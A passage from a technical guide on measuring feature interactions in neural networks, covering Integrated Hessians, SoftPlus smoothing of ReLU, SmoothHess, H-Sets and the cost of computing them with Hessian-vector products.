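Now let f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). At the point (2u, u) the pre-activation is u, so the unit is on along the whole path. The function there looks exactly like x₁ − x₂. Integrated Hessians gives self terms of 2 and −1 and mixed terms of 0, which add up to the correct output change of 1. Nothing in the result suggests a problem, but the two-feature difference is

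f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1.

Lowering x₁ to 0 reduces the output by 1 when x₂ is 1 and by 2 when x₂ is 0. The features therefore interact, but the kink that causes this lies between the input and one of the other corners, away from the path. So completeness can hold exactly even when the scores don't reflect an interaction at all.

This happens in every ReLU network without bias terms when the baseline is zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number, so no unit switches on or off along a straight line from the origin. Integrated Hessians therefore gives every pair of features a mixed term of 0, whatever the network has learned. A different baseline can avoid this. The path from (0, 2) to (2, 1) crosses the kink two thirds of the way along, and the mixed term is 0.18.

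### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with

SoftPlus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^{βz}),

keep the weights, and apply Integrated Hessians to the result. The journal text prints the exponent as −βx, which would give a smooth version of ReLU(−x). The derivatives in the paper's appendix have the correct sign.

The slope of SoftPlus is 1/(1 + e^{−βz}), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is a bump of area 1 with height β/4 at z = 0, and a larger β makes the bump narrower. For the two examples, the mixed terms are:

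| β | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | −0.118 |
| 10 | 0.169 | −0.229 |
| 100 | 0.173 | −0.055 |
| 1000 | 0.173 | −0.009 |
| Limit | 0.173 | 0 |

For the first function, β = 10 is close to the limit, while β = 1 spreads the bump so widely that much of it falls beyond the ends of the path. The second function behaves differently because its path starts on the kink. The path covers about 0.23 of the bump's area at β = 1 and practically half at β = 10. As β grows further, that half moves towards the baseline, where the weight u(−ln u) is zero. The score at β = 10 has the right sign, but its size depends mostly on β.

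Too much smoothing can also create interactions. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) is active everywhere between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it simply adds the two features there. With β = 1 its mixed term is about 0.03, because the wide bump reaches into a region where the original unit has no curvature.

Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus also changes the network's output. SoftPlus is greater than ReLU everywhere, and the gap is largest at zero, where it equals (ln 2)/β, or 0.069 for β = 10. The gaps are all positive, so their effects can cancel only if the weights that follow have different signs. In a network with one hidden layer, the output can change by at most (ln 2)/β times the sum of the absolute output weights. With 50 units and output weights of size 0.1, that limit is 0.35 at β = 10. In deeper networks, later layers can enlarge or shrink the changes from earlier ones.

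Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that the replacement changes outputs and attributions only minimally. Torop and colleagues more carefully state that the smoothed network and its gradient approach the originals as β goes to infinity, a guarantee that does not cover small β.

### What smoothing saves

A small β does make the integral easier to compute. For a single unit f(x) = SoftPlus_β(w·x) with d features, Janizek and colleagues bound the number of interpolation points k needed for an error of at most ε by

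k ≤ O(dβ²/ε).

The β² comes from the slope of the second derivative, which is at most β²/(6√3), or about 0.1β². When a sum over evenly spaced points approximates an integral, the error is at most proportional to the integrand's steepest slope divided by the number of points. The factor d appears because all d features can change the pre-activation at once. The printed proof ignores the weight αβ and has a factor of 1/k where the double sum needs 1/k², so the bound in its last inequality does not shrink as k grows. The slope argument gives the same rate without those steps.

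They then tested whether deeper networks behave the same way. They built two networks with random weights, one with 5 hidden layers and one with 10, with 50 units in each layer. For 10 random inputs with 100 features each, they computed Integrated Hessians with β set to 1, 5, 10 and 20, using up to about 200 points. The error was the difference between the output and the sum of the scores, as a fraction of the output. It fell faster for smaller β in both networks, and the effect was stronger in the deeper one.

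These networks were untrained, so the test gives only a rough idea of how many points a trained model needs. It also measures only numerical integration error. The scores for a smoothed network should add up to that network's output change, and they can do so exactly even when the smoothed network differs a lot from the original.

### Comparing the smoothed network with the original

When SoftPlus replaces ReLU, Integrated Hessians explains the SoftPlus network rather than the original. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025), which uses the same replacement to measure curvature and interactions, notes that predictions may shift slightly during the analysis and restores the original activations afterwards. This brings back the original predictions, but the scores were still computed on the smoothed network.

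The simplest comparison is between the two networks' outputs at the input and at the baseline. If the output changes by 4.0 from baseline to input in the original network but by only 2.9 in the smoothed one, pair attributions that sum to 2.9 cannot fully explain the original change. For a classifier, the two networks should also predict the same class.

An analyst can next compare the original ReLU network's IG attributions, which need only first derivatives, with the row sums from the smoothed network. A large difference for a feature means that smoothing has changed how the model uses it. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because different mixed terms can add up to the same row sum.

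Repeating the analysis with a larger β tests the mixed terms themselves. If a score settles as β increases, like the first column of the table above, it reflects a kink that the path crosses, but if it keeps shrinking, it comes from the smoothing. Each increase in β also requires more interpolation points, so the scores can be compared only once completeness holds again.

The two-feature difference needs only four outputs of the original network per pair, and it is the only one of these checks that would have detected the interaction in ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its size should differ from Γ_ij, because Integrated Hessians assigns part of a joint effect to the self terms. A pair with a strong score and a difference near zero, or a weak score and a large difference, needs a closer look. The analyst should also check some pairs with low scores, because checking only the top of the ranking cannot reveal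 a missed interaction.

Replacing ReLU may also leave other kinks in place. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, is piecewise linear too: max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The convolutional sentiment network of Janizek and colleagues contains max pooling, so its scores may omit interactions that arise in those layers. Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus in that formula gives a smooth version, (1/β) log(e^{βa} + e^{βb}).

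### SmoothHess: smoothing the output instead

SoftPlus smooths each unit inside the network, which makes it hard to say which inputs around x influence the result. For a single unit without a bias, the replacement is close to averaging the gradient over nearby inputs with roughly Gaussian weights. Torop and colleagues point out that this theory does not extend to several units and layers. Their method, SmoothHess, averages the network's output directly:

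h(x) = E[f(x + δ)],

where δ is a random displacement from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The function h has derivatives of every order, even though f has kinks. SmoothHess is the Hessian of h at the input.

The obvious way to estimate it would be to average the Hessian of f over random displacements, but every one of those Hessians is zero. The solution is to let the second derivative act on the Gaussian instead of on the network. The gradient of h is the average gradient of f, which is the older attribution method SmoothGrad:

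∇h(x) = E[∇f(x + δ)] = ∫ ∇f(z) q(z − x) dz,

where q is the density of δ. In the last expression x appears only inside q. Differentiating a Gaussian density gives

∇ₓ q(z − x) = Σ⁻¹(z − x) q(z − x),

and so

∇²h(x) = ∫ Σ⁻¹(z − x) ∇f(z)ᵀ q(z − x) dz = E[Σ⁻¹ δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ].

The right-hand side contains only gradients of the original network. The equation is a version of Stein's lemma, a result from statistics that exchanges a derivative for multiplication by the Gaussian variable. In the standard second-order version, which assumes a continuous gradient, the right-hand side equals the average Hessian of f. This equality fails for a ReLU network because the average Hessian is zero. Torop and colleagues prove that the right-hand side still equals the Hessian of h for every function whose slope is bounded, which includes ReLU networks and their softmax probabilities.

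With the same variance σ² for every feature and no correlations, the entry for features i and j is

E[δ_i × ∂f/∂x_j (x + δ)] / σ².

It is positive if the slope in feature j tends to be larger where feature i is larger. This is the usual meaning of a mixed derivative, measured over a neighbourhood instead of at a point.

### Estimating it and checking the code

To estimate the matrix, Torop and colleagues draw n displacements, compute the gradient at each displaced input, and average:

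Ĥ° = (1/n) Σ_m Σ⁻¹ δ_m ∇f(x + δ_m)ᵀ, Ĥ = ½(Ĥ° + Ĥ°ᵀ).

Here Σ_m is a sum over the n samples and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse covariance matrix. The second step is necessary because a finite sample does not give a symmetric matrix. Averaging the same gradients without the factor Σ⁻¹δ gives SmoothGrad with almost no extra computation.

Torop and colleagues found that the estimate can converge faster if each displacement δ is paired with −δ. A likely reason is that pairing exactly cancels the part of the gradient that stays constant around the input, while independent samples cancel it only on average.

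A single unit provides an exact test. For ReLU(w·x + b) with pre-activation a at the input, the formula reduces to

w_i w_j × (density at a of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖).

The same relation appears in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, where averaging ReLU over random pre-activations gives a second derivative equal to their density at the kink. In both examples, a = 1 and ‖w‖ = √2. With σ = 0.5, SmoothHess gives 0.21 for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) and −0.21 for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), so it detects the interaction that the straight path missed. With σ = 0.1, both values are nearly zero because displacements that small almost never reach the kink.

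This test is worth running on any implementation. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the matrix to its transpose without halving the result, so a literal copy would return twice the correct values.

Torop and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error, measured as the largest factor by which the matrix Ĥ − ∇²h can stretch a vector, is at most ε if

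n ≥ (4/ε²) × max over ± of (C^± √d + √(log(4/γ)/c^±))².

For a fixed smoothing level, the number of samples thus grows in proportion to d/ε² when d is large. The constants C^± and c^± depend on the network and on Σ, and the theorem does not give their values, so an analyst cannot use it to determine whether 1,000 samples are enough. It is more practical to compute the matrix twice with independent samples and compare the results. Less smoothing generally requires more samples, because the factor Σ⁻¹δ grows as σ shrinks.

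The choice of σ depends on the size of the neighbourhood of interest. When the number of dimensions d is large, a Gaussian displacement almost always has a length close to σ√d, so one can set σ = r/√d to study changes of length r. For a 28 × 28 image and r = 1, this gives σ = 1/28, or about 0.036 per pixel. The variance can also differ between features, for instance when they have different units.

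### How well SmoothHess worked

Torop and colleagues first compared the two kinds of smoothing on a function with known interactions, Kx₁x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. They trained a 6-layer ReLU network to memorize the function on a fine grid of points with both coordinates between −2 and 2, then measured the interaction at the origin, where the quadrants meet. Weighting the quadrants equally gives an interaction of (5 + 3 + 12 − 10)/4 = 2.5.

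SmoothHess stayed close to 2.5 for variances from about 0.003 to 1. At smaller variances, it reflected small irregularities in the trained network. The SoftPlus Hessian matched 2.5 only in a narrow range of β, somewhere between 100 and about 3,000. A Gaussian with equal variances weights all directions equally, so SmoothHess's correct result follows from its definition. SoftPlus's uneven weighting of the quadrants at most values of β is the more informative finding.

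The second test asked how well each method's gradient and Hessian predict the network's output near an input. The prediction for a displacement v is

f(x) + Gᵀv + ½ vᵀHv,

and the error is the average squared difference from the true output over all displacements up to a given length. The test covered three image data sets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR10 photographs), two outputs per network (a class logit and an internal neuron) and three maximum lengths. SmoothHess combined with SmoothGrad had the lowest error in all 18 settings. For the class logit on CIFAR10, the errors were:

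| Method | Length up to 0.25 | Up to 0.5 | Up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothHess and SmoothGrad | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| SoftPlus Hessian and gradient | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad alone | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary gradient alone | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

The margin over SoftPlus was about a tenth for some outputs on handwritten digits and more than a factor of ten for the internal neuron on CIFAR10. Torop and colleagues tried over 100 values of β and only three of σ, so a lack of tuning does not explain SoftPlus's worse results. Adding second-order terms also helped both methods, which shows that the matrices contain information about the networks. However, the test compares Hessians at the input. It does not evaluate SoftPlus as part of Integrated Hessians, which is meant to account for the change from a distant baseline.

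Torop and colleagues used the same approximations to design small changes to images that would make the classifier mislabel them. The attacks that used SmoothHess with SmoothGrad were the strongest, or tied for strongest, in 14 of 15 settings.

They also applied the method to spirometry, a lung test in which a patient blows into a device that records the exhaled volume over time. Clinicians usually discard a recording if the patient coughs. The researchers trained a network on these discarded recordings from the UK Biobank, a large health database, to predict how much air the patient can exhale in one second. They grouped the measurements into half-second intervals and looked at interactions with the first interval.

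In a recording with an early cough, the curve flattened while the patient stopped exhaling. The first interval had a fairly low attribution and interacted most strongly with those flat stretches. In a recording without an early cough, the first interval had a high attribution and weaker interactions. This fits the idea that the network uses signs of a cough to reinterpret the start of the curve, but two recordings are too few to establish it.

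A comparison of two architectures is somewhat more convincing, because its outcome could be predicted in advance. A network whose convolution filters span only a short time should mainly combine nearby measurements. SmoothHess found mostly short-range interactions in that network and long-range ones in a network with wider filters.

SmoothHess uses no path or baseline, so it doesn't satisfy completeness, and its entries don't add up to the prediction or to any output change. They describe the network's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input. Like the input Hessian, the matrix is close to zero if the network is saturated throughout that neighbourhood. The full matrix is also too large for ordinary photographs, where it would have about 10¹⁰ entries.

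Integrated Hessians can be applied directly to h because h is smooth. One would estimate SmoothHess at each interpolation point and integrate. The scores, including the first-order parts from SmoothGrad, would add up to h(x) − h(x'). This would multiply the number of gradients by the number of interpolation points, and sampling noise would affect every score.

### Networks that are already smooth

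Many models don't need their activation function replaced. DistilBERT, the transformer in the sentiment examples, uses GELU, which is shaped like ReLU but has a rounded corner, so Janizek and colleagues could apply Integrated Hessians without modifying the model. The scores then describe the model that people use. Someone who is about to train a network and knows that interactions will matter can avoid the problem by choosing GELU or SoftPlus from the start. Retraining an existing ReLU network with GELU is less attractive, because the new network may learn different interactions even if it is equally accurate.

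### The Hessian of the loss

A ReLU classifier has a nonzero Hessian if one differentiates its loss or its softmax probabilities instead of a logit. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive it exactly. Let p be the vector of class probabilities and W the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the logits. For the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when the correct class has a high probability, the input Hessian is

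H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The logits are linear around the input, so all this curvature comes from the softmax and the loss.

With two classes, the formula simplifies to

H_ij = p₁p₂ w_i w_j,

where w is the difference between the gradients of the two logits. Every entry is a product of two first-order slopes and a common factor. Two features that the logits simply add therefore get a nonzero entry as long as each has some effect. The matrix can't show whether the network combines the features anywhere before its output layer.

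Singla and colleagues use this Hessian in a method called CASO, for context-aware second-order interpretation, which scores single features instead of pairs. It looks for the change v to the input that maximizes

gᵀv + ½ vᵀHv − λ₁‖v‖₁ − λ₂‖v‖₂²,

where g is the gradient of the loss. The first two terms predict how much the loss will rise. The λ₁ term penalizes the sum of the absolute changes and so favours changing few features, and the λ₂ term limits the overall size of the change. The features that change most count as important. The first-order version, CAFO, leaves out the Hessian.

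They also prove that the Hessian often makes little difference. When the predicted class has a probability near 1 and there are many classes, H is nearly a single vector multiplied by its own transpose, and that vector is almost parallel to the gradient. The second-order term then increases most in nearly the same direction as the first-order term. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, CASO and CAFO (both without the λ₁ penalty) gave similar results for confident predictions and different ones for uncertain predictions. Consistent with this, a later faithfulness test by Mehrotra and colleagues gave CASO and CAFO the same average scores to two decimal places for four networks on each of two data sets.

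CASO is thus a reasonable way to find features that would jointly raise the loss of an uncertain classifier. But its Hessian, like the logit's, misses interactions inside a ReLU network, even though it is not all zeros.

### The activation in H-Sets

Mehrotra and colleagues report that SoftPlus gave noisy interactions in their image classifiers. For H-Sets they say that they replaced ReLU with

h(z) = 1 + z/√(z² + τ) for z < 0, and

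h(z) = z/√(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0,

where τ is a small positive number. This cannot be right as a replacement for ReLU. The function approaches 1 for large z, where ReLU keeps growing. It also jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0, so it isn't even continuous.

The formula comes from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), a paper on attacks that fool a classifier and its explanation at the same time. These attacks need the gradient of an explanation that is itself a gradient, so they have the same problem with a zero Hessian. The paper replaces the slope of ReLU with h during back-propagation, with τ around 10⁻⁴, and leaves the activation unchanged. h levels off at 1 for large z because it stands in for ReLU's slope, which is 1 for positive z.

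The source also has this jump, which affects the curvature. The function h rises by 1 on each side of zero, so the total area under its derivative is 2, while the true slope of ReLU rises by 1 only once. The downward jump at z = 0 would correct this, but automatic differentiation ignores jumps. For a single unit that the path or the averaging crosses completely, the computed curvature would be about twice what it should be. This may be harmless for an attack that needs only a useful direction, but it could matter for H-Sets, which compares Hessian entries with a fixed threshold.

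A version without the jump is

(z + √(z² + τ))/2.

It approaches ReLU on both sides, and its slope increases monotonically from 0 to 1. At the kink it lies √τ/2 above ReLU, which is about 0.016 for the τ = 0.001 that Mehrotra and colleagues use in their plots. Anyone reproducing H-Sets should check which function the released code uses, and whether the code applies that function to the activation or only to its slope.

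The finding that SoftPlus is noisy is also useful only if β is given. A very large β concentrates the curvature in tall, narrow bumps, so the Hessian at a single input depends heavily on which units are near their kinks. The repaired function with τ = 0.001 has the same peak curvature as SoftPlus with β of about 63, so it could be noisy for the same reason. Mehrotra and colleagues support their preference with plots and a remark about less noisy explanations, but give no measurements that separate the effect of the function's shape from that of the amount of smoothing.

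### Which option to choose

Integrated Hessians can be applied directly to a network that already uses GELU or another smooth activation, after a check for max pooling. For a ReLU network, SoftPlus with Integrated Hessians is the better choice for explaining why the output differs from its value at a baseline. A β of 10 is a reasonable start when pre-activations typically change by a few units along the path. β is high enough when the outputs and IG attributions match those of the original network and raising it further no longer changes the leading pair scores. SmoothHess is the better choice for learning how features interact near the input, with σ set by the size of the changes that matter.

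Changing the activation will not solve the problem if the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, or if pair scores keep shrinking as β grows. In these cases, one can use another meaningful baseline or compute two-feature differences on the original network for the pairs of interest.

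## Computing the scores: procedure, cost and convergence

An analyst with a smooth model and a baseline can compute Integrated Hessians in a few lines of code. The amount of computation depends mainly on how much of the matrix the analyst needs. A sentence takes about a thousand passes through the network, but the full matrix for an ordinary photograph would take millions.

### The procedure

1. Choose one output to explain, usually a logit. Switch the network to inference mode, since dropout would otherwise disable random units at every evaluation.
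2. Divide the line from baseline to input into n equal intervals and put an interpolation point in the middle of each. The m-th point is z_m = x' + u_mΔ, with u_m = (m − ½)/n.
3. At each point, compute the gradient and the parts of the Hessian that the analysis needs.
4. For each pair, add up the Hessian entries with weights W_m and multiply by the two distances from the baseline: Δ_i Δ_j Σ_m W_m ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (z_m).
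5. For each self term, compute the same sum with j = i and add the first-order part, Δ_i Σ_m V_m ∂f/∂x_i (z_m).
6. Compare the sum of all the scores with f(x) − f(x').

The weights come from the single-integral form derived earlier. W_m is the area under u(−ln u) over the m-th interval, and V_m is the area under −ln u. For an interval from a to b, these areas are

W = G(b) − G(a), where G(u) = u²/4 − (u²/2) ln u, and

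V = F(b) − F(a), where F(u) = u − u ln u,

with G(0) = F(0) = 0. Using areas instead of the heights of the curves avoids trouble near the baseline, where −ln u grows without limit.

In a language model, the features are the coordinates of the word embeddings, because one cannot differentiate with respect to a word's index in the vocabulary. Janizek and colleagues compute scores for these coordinates and then add them up to get scores for words.

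### One sum instead of two

The published procedure approximates the double integral directly. It takes k evenly spaced values of α and k of β, evaluates the second derivative at x' + αβΔ for every combination, and averages the results with weight αβ. This uses k² evaluations, so 256 evaluations give only 16 values of each variable. Many combinations also give the same point, since 2/16 × 6/16 equals 3/16 × 4/16, for example. A 16 × 16 grid has only 97 different products, so a program that doesn't reuse results performs more than twice as many evaluations as necessary.

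The printed formula also uses the values 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, which are too high on average. For f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each of the four scores comes out as ¼(1 + 1/k)² instead of ¼. The sum of the scores should be 1:

| Evaluations | Double sum as printed | Single sum with the weights above |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.56 | 1.004 |
| 49 | 1.31 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.13 | 1.000 |

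Using the midpoints (ℓ − ½)/k, for ℓ = 1 to k, removes the error for this function. But even with midpoints, the error of the double sum for a smooth model shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the total number of evaluations, while that of the single sum shrinks almost as fast as 1/n². The single sum therefore seems better whenever there is one baseline.

For Expected Hessians, Janizek and colleagues draw a new baseline and a new product αβ for each sample. The error of the average over n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. They used 200 samples for the heart disease model, which they thought was probably more than necessary.

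### Hessian-vector products

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, regardless of the number of features. A Hessian-vector product extends this to second derivatives without building the Hessian. For a fixed vector v,

Hv = ∇(∇f · v).

One computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result. For f = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ and v = (0, 1), the dot product is 3x₁, and its gradient is (3, 0), the second column of the Hessian. The guide *Why HVP, not full H* credits the technique to Pearlmutter (1994).

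Software can do the second differentiation backwards, like the first, or forwards, by tracking how each step of the gradient calculation changes as the input moves along v. The forward version usually uses less memory and also returns the gradient, which is also used in the self terms. In JAX, a Python library for automatic differentiation, `jax.jvp(jax.grad(f), (z,), (v,))` returns the gradient and its derivative along v.

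A benchmark from ICLR Blogposts measured the time and memory needed for Hessian-vector products on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. In JAX, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient for a residual network, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers, possibly because the compiler did not yet support some of the operations. The benchmark's overall estimate is that a Hessian-vector product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and uses two to three times as much memory. These figures are a rough guide for Integrated Hessians, because the benchmark took derivatives with respect to a network's weights instead of its inputs and used a 2023 version of PyTorch.

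### Counting the products

If v is 1 for feature i and 0 elsewhere, the Hessian-vector product Hv contains the second derivatives of the model's output with respect to feature i and each feature. One product per interpolation point therefore gives the whole row of scores for feature i, which is enough to explain that feature's attribution. With 50 points, this takes 50 products, regardless of the number of features.

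The full matrix needs one product per feature at each point, or kd products for k points and d features. A forum answer in *Get loss, gradient and hessian in one go* gives the same count for a single Hessian, with one further pass for each component of the gradient. Janizek and colleagues give O(kd²) passes, which counts each of the d² entries separately even though a single pass returns d of them. O(kd²) is still the right count for the numbers that a program has to add up and store.

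With 500 features and 50 integration points, Integrated Hessians should take less computation than ArchDetect, although the O(kd²) count would make it look far slower. ArchDetect needs about two new model outputs for each of the 124,750 pairs, or about 250,000 in total, even if it reuses all the outputs that pairs share. Integrated Hessians needs 25,000 Hessian-vector products. In theory each takes about as much computation as four outputs, so the total is equivalent to about 100,000 outputs.

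The products at one point also don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can compute many at once. In a small example in PyTorch's tutorial on Jacobians and Hessians, computing the rows of a matrix of first derivatives in a batch reduced the time from 1.39 to 0.38 milliseconds.

Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on a five-layer SoftPlus network with 128 units per layer. They computed all pairwise scores for 1,000 samples, with 5, 50 and 500 input features. As the number of features grew, Integrated Hessians became faster than several of the simpler methods. Its speed advantage over Shapley methods was much larger. The researchers estimated the Shapley interaction index from 200 random samples per pair. With 500 features, the calculation could not finish, and they projected that it would have taken 1,000 hours.

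That estimate is plausible. Each sample requires four model outputs, so 124,750 pairs with 200 samples each, over 1,000 inputs, require about 100 billion outputs. But the estimate describes one simple sampling scheme, and other Shapley methods may need fewer. The test measured only speed, so 200 samples may be too few or too many for a given accuracy.

### Scores for words and other groups

Few people want scores for individual embedding coordinates. For a sentence of 20 words with 768 coordinates each, the full matrix would need 15,360 Hessian-vector products at every point, one for each coordinate, while scores for pairs of words need only 20, one for each word.

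To see why, let A and B be the sets of coordinates of two words. Let Δ_A be the vector Δ with every coordinate outside A set to zero, and define Δ_B in the same way. The score for the two words is the sum of the scores of their coordinates:

Γ_AB = Σ_{i∈A} Σ_{j∈B} Γ_ij = ∫₀¹ u(−ln u) Δ_Aᵀ H(x' + uΔ) Δ_B du.

The Hessian enters the score for words A and B only through the product Δ_AᵀHΔ_B, where Δ_A and Δ_B are the two words' slices of Δ. HΔ_B can therefore be computed once, and its dot product with each other word's slice gives B's score with that word. Its dot product with Δ_B gives the second-order part of B's score with itself. That score also includes the first-order parts of B's coordinates, which come from the gradient.

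For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ belong to word A, and x₃ and x₄ to word B. Let f = x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₄. With a zero baseline and an input of all ones, HΔ_B is (1, 2, 0, 0). Its dot product with Δ_A is 3, and multiplying by the total weight of ¼ gives a score of ¾. Adding the coordinate scores Γ₁₃ = ¼ and Γ₂₄ = ½ gives the same result.

| Scores wanted for 20 words | Products per point | Products for 50 points |
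|---|---|---|
| All pairs of coordinates | 15,360 | 768,000 |
| All pairs of words | 20 | 1,000 |
| One word with all others | 1 | 50 |

The shortcut is exact, and the word scores satisfy completeness. The shortcut loses only the detail about individual coordinates, which rarely have a meaning of their own.

The same method works for any fixed groups, such as regions of an image or measurements from one sensor. For images it is often the only practical option. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so its full matrix has about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries. Storing them in 32-bit precision takes about 90 gigabytes, and computing them with 50 points takes 7.5 million products. Dividing the image into 50 regions reduces the matrix to 2,500 entries and the computation to 2,500 products.

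### How many points, and when to stop

Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 samples were enough for most problems and fewer than 300 were enough for all. They used 256 for the sentiment models. Larger models and inputs with more features generally need more samples. So do networks with less smoothing (a larger β), because their curvature lies in narrower stretches of the path.

These numbers are starting points, and completeness provides a direct test of whether they are sufficient. The completeness error is the difference between the sum of all the scores and f(x) − f(x'). An analyst can double the number of points until the error is small, say below 1% of the output change. When the output change is close to zero, it is better to divide the error by the sum of the absolute IG attributions instead.

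The scores can add up to the correct total even when every nonzero score is wrong. For f = x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ with a zero baseline and an input of all ones, the output change is 0. The printed double sum with 49 evaluations makes every nonzero score 31% too large, but the errors from the two products cancel, so the completeness error is exactly zero.

Comparing each row with its feature's IG attribution is a stricter test. In this example, the first row adds up to 0.65, while the attribution is 0.5. The comparison is also cheap enough to do before computing the full matrix. The product HΔ adds up each row of the Hessian with the right factors Δ_j, so one product and one gradient per point give all the row sums:

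Δ_i Σ_m [W_m (HΔ)_i + V_m ∂f/∂x_i] at the points z_m.

Multiplying the plain average of the same gradients by Δ_i gives the IG attributions. With 15,360 features, an analyst can therefore find a suitable number of points using two passes per point instead of thousands.

Errors can still cancel within a row, so the last step should be to recompute the highest-ranked pairs with twice as many points and check that their scores barely change. None of these tests can detect an interaction that the path misses, as in the ReLU(x₁ − x₂) example.

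### Attention, precision and software

Many transformers use fused attention, which computes attention in a single step on the graphics processor to save time and memory. The usual versions provide first derivatives but not second derivatives. In the PyTorch forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user who tried to compute the Hessian of a GPT model got an error that the derivative of the attention routine's backward pass "is not implemented". Another user solved the problem by writing attention as separate matrix multiplications and a softmax. The setting `SDPBackend.MATH` also switches PyTorch to its own unfused version.

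The unfused version uses more memory, which becomes a problem for long texts. *JVP Flash Attention* (Morehead, 2025) offers a fused routine that supports Hessian-vector products. In a 16-bit test with 128 tokens and no mask, it used 4.1 megabytes instead of 16.5 and took 0.46 milliseconds instead of 0.61. However, it failed the gradient check for 32 and 64 tokens when the mask was a table of numbers added to the attention scores. Those lengths are typical for sentences, so anyone who uses the routine should first compare it with the unfused version on their own model.

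Two other methods avoid second derivatives completely. SmoothHess, from Torop and colleagues, needs only gradients, so it works with any attention routine that can be trained. One can also approximate a Hessian-vector product by the difference between two gradients,

Hv ≈ [∇f(z + εv) − ∇f(z − εv)] / 2ε,

with a small number ε. This costs two gradients per product, but subtracting two nearly equal gradients magnifies rounding errors.

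Rounding matters even without this subtraction. NVIDIA's *Attention* documentation lists only the two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, for its fused attention on some graphics processors. These store about three and two significant digits, respectively. The pair scores in the convolutional sentiment network were all within about 0.0015 of zero, and rounding at that precision could easily hide them. It is safer to convert the model to 32-bit precision before explaining it, and to recompute a few small scores in 64-bit. In 32-bit precision, the e^{βz} term in SoftPlus overflows once βz exceeds about 88, but the functions built into the main libraries avoid this.

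Janizek and colleagues published path_explain, a library that computes both Integrated Hessians and Expected Hessians. They wrote it for TensorFlow 2.0, according to PyPI's *Path Explain* page. The latest version listed by piwheels' *path-explain* (2020) is 0.0.7, from September 2021, and as of May 2024, Ecosyste.ms dated the last code change to January 2022. The library is useful for reproducing the published examples, but for a current PyTorch or JAX model, it is probably easier to program the steps above.

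The library's text example shows how much computation the grouping shortcut can save. It pads every sentence to 128 tokens, which makes 98,304 coordinates, and processes one interpolation point at a time because the Hessian is so large. The baseline consists entirely of padding tokens, so Δ is zero wherever the sentence has padding, and only the real words need a product. The example also has the model treat padding as real words, a simplification that is not quite right, according to its documentation. Code adapted from the example should use the correct mask.

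### H-Sets: a few rows of the Hessian

Fixed groups suit words better than pixels, because it is not obvious in advance which pixels belong together. H-Sets, the image method by Mehrotra and colleagues, uses the Hessian to find the groups:

1. The Segment Anything Model, a general image segmentation network, divides the image into regions.
2. The method picks the feature with the highest IG attribution in a region as the seed.
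3. It computes the seed's row of the input Hessian and adds every feature whose entry exceeds a threshold μ.
4. If the set is not yet full, it computes the rows of the newly added features and adds their partners in the same way.
5. It stops at ν features and moves to another region, until it has five sets.

The standard threshold is 0.5. A set can contain up to 2,000 features for ImageNet (general photographs) and 3,000 for CUB (bird photographs). For ImageNet, this cap limits the work to about 10,000 rows, all at the input, instead of the 7.5 million products of a full Integrated Hessians matrix.

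H-Sets compares the signed entry with the threshold, so it never groups two pixels on the basis that they weaken each other's effect. Redundant evidence, such as two visible eyes when either is enough to recognize an animal, could therefore end up in different sets or in none. Comparing the absolute value with the threshold would avoid this.

To score a set, H-Sets no longer uses the Hessian. It draws random subsets T of the set and, for each, measures how steeply the output changes when the features in T move together from baseline to input. If â_T is the vector Δ restricted to T and rescaled to length 1, the score of the subset is

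∫₀¹ |∇f(x' + αΔ) · â_T| dα,

and the score of the set is the sum over the sampled subsets. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 subsets and as many steps along the path.

They describe these scores as Harsanyi dividends, another name for the pure joint effects J_S. But a pure joint effect requires alternating plus and minus signs, and this sum has none. For x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, the set of both features gets a positive score. The scores therefore measure how important a set is, as ArchAttribute roughly does, not how strongly its members interact. The scores also cannot satisfy the stated bound that their sum is at most f(x) − f(x'). For f = −x₁, raising x₁ makes f(x) − f(x') negative, but the absolute value makes the score positive.

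Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 correctly classified images with four networks. They removed the highest-scoring pixels first, filled the gaps with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels, and averaged the drop in the network's output. A larger drop means that the highlighted pixels mattered more to the network. The results for ImageNet were:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV3 |
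|---|---|---|---|---|
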